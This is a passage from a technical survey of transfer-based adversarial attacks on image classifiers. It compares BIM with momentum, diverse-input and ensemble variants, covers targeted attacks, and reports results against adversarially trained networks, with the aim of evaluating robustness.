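The best-known successor to BIM adds momentum, which carries information from earlier gradients into each new step. Dong, Liao and colleagues start with a running total g of zero and update it at each step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line divides the gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so that a step with an unusually large gradient doesn't dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total remains. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Transfer was best with μ at about 1.

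Suppose a pixel's normalised gradient entry is 3, −1, 2, −1 and 2 over five steps, in some small unit. BIM moves the pixel up, down, up, down and up, so it ends one step above where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4, 3 and 5, which are all positive, so momentum moves the pixel up five times.

At a budget of 16, momentum raised the average transfer rate across the twelve pairs from 24% to 52% and still fooled the surrogate on nearly every image. Dong, Liao and colleagues attribute the gain to steadier directions that escape poor local maxima, and they found that successive perturbations were more similar than with BIM. They also acknowledge that steadier directions give a larger L2 size, which may itself help transfer. Comparisons of BIM and momentum at the same L-infinity budget should therefore also report L2 sizes.

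Other successors change how the attack computes the gradient. The diverse-inputs method randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation has to work on slightly different versions of the image. The translation-invariant method smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. Zhang and colleagues combined both methods with momentum. The next table compares this combination to plain BIM, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, cross-entropy as the loss and a budget of 16.

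| Target | BIM | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 75.4% | 99.3% |
| VGG16 | 76.4% | 98.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.2% | 99.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.3% | 98.2% |
| Inception v3 | 34.8% | 82.4% |

The combined method more than doubles the success rate on Inception v3. A low success rate for plain BIM is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe from transferred examples.

Attacking several surrogates at once can also improve transfer. Dong, Liao and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the examples on a fourth. Against Inception v3, plain BIM succeeded 72.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% from the best single surrogate, and adding momentum raised this to 87.9%. Petrov and Hospedales found no consistent benefit from ensembles, but theirs combined networks from the same family, which may share more irregularities.

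Momentum and diverse inputs do not always improve on BIM's transfer. Dong and colleagues observed no improvement in their CIFAR-10 benchmark. This exception may be due to the dataset, the settings or the targets, most of which had defences. In their transfer tests, BIM took ten steps of 0.15ε, so a pixel could move 1.5 times the budget before clipping. Reversals in a pixel's direction therefore hinder BIM less, which leaves momentum less to improve.

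Even so, researchers who want a strong transfer test now rarely choose plain BIM. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) runs its black-box tests with VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also corrects each gradient for how much gradients vary around the current image. The 13 black-box attacks that Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested in *RobustBlack* include momentum and several later methods, but not plain BIM or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

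More iterations did not weaken these newer methods. When Djilani and colleagues ran the momentum method for five times as many iterations, its success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 88.8% to 93.8%. The surrogate was a wider network of the same family, so this result is weak evidence about transfer between very different architectures.

### Targeted transfer

On ImageNet, plain BIM almost never makes a second network output the exact class the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 200 iterations at a budget of 16, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and it produced the chosen class on the surrogate for 92.4% of images. The table shows its success rates on other networks, alongside those of the combined method with two different losses.

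| Target | BIM | Combined method, cross-entropy | Combined method, relative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 38.2% | 70.2% |
| VGG16 | 0.3% | 26.5% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.0% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 10.6% | 27.5% |
| Inception v3 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 9.3% |

Untargeted BIM fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.4% of images, but targeted BIM produced the chosen class on only 0.5%. On average, the chosen class was far from being predicted, ranking 321st out of 1,000, where rank 1 is the predicted class.

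The choice of loss matters much more here than in the untargeted tests. With cross-entropy, the gradient nearly vanishes once the surrogate gives the chosen class a probability near 1. Zhang and colleagues' relative cross-entropy subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes. Its gradient with respect to the logits stays constant, so the attack keeps increasing the chosen class's margin after it has succeeded on the surrogate. A high κ serves a similar purpose in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

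Using several surrogates helps targeted attacks, but less than it helps untargeted ones. Dong, Liao and colleagues attacked six networks at once with a perturbation budget of 48, three times the usual one. BIM made an ordinary seventh network predict the chosen class for 3.3% to 9.0% of images, and its momentum variant did so for 11.4% to 17.6%.

Targeted transfer succeeds much more often on datasets with few classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with momentum and cross-entropy, it succeeded on 88% to 96% of CIFAR-10 images but only 11% to 16% of CIFAR-100 images, which span 100 classes. Carlini and Wagner's near-100% transfer at a high κ is a poor guide to targeted transfer between ImageNet architectures, because it came from MNIST, which has ten classes, and from networks with a shared architecture.

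### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training protects a network against transferred examples much better than changing the architecture does. Dong, Liao and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks whose training data included adversarial examples made on other networks. With a perturbation budget of 16, BIM examples from a single ordinary surrogate fooled these networks on 4% to 9% of images, and momentum examples on 8% to 26%. With six surrogates, including the two adversarially trained networks not under attack, momentum examples fooled the target on 23% to 40% of images. Dong, Liao and colleagues concluded that these defences were still vulnerable.

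Djilani and colleagues tested stronger defences at a budget of 4/255, a quarter as large, using an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's label, whether or not the original label was correct. LGV, an attack that averages over many variations of the surrogate's weights, succeeded against an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of 5,000 images. The next table shows the success rates of LGV, momentum and AutoAttack on adversarially trained targets. AutoAttack has full access to the target.

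| Adversarially trained target | Momentum | LGV | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 42.9% |
| Swin-L | 0.6% | 1.0% | 26.0% |

The WideResNet-50-2 in the third row has the same architecture as the surrogate, yet the momentum attack fooled it on only 1.3% of images. For these targets, differences in training affect transfer far more than differences in architecture. The AutoAttack column shows that the networks have many adversarial examples within the budget that the transfer attacks miss, so a low transfer rate does not mean that a network is robust.

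An attacker can recover some of the loss by using an adversarially trained surrogate. Against robust targets, this raised success rates by an average of about 6.4 percentage points. For Ghost, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, the rate on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against ordinary targets, however, robust surrogates lowered success rates by an average of 35 points. Testers should therefore run the attack from both kinds of surrogate and report both rates, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the surrogate happens to match the target.

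Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. It ranked second of their nine defences against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, because examples made on an ordinary surrogate transfer to it easily.
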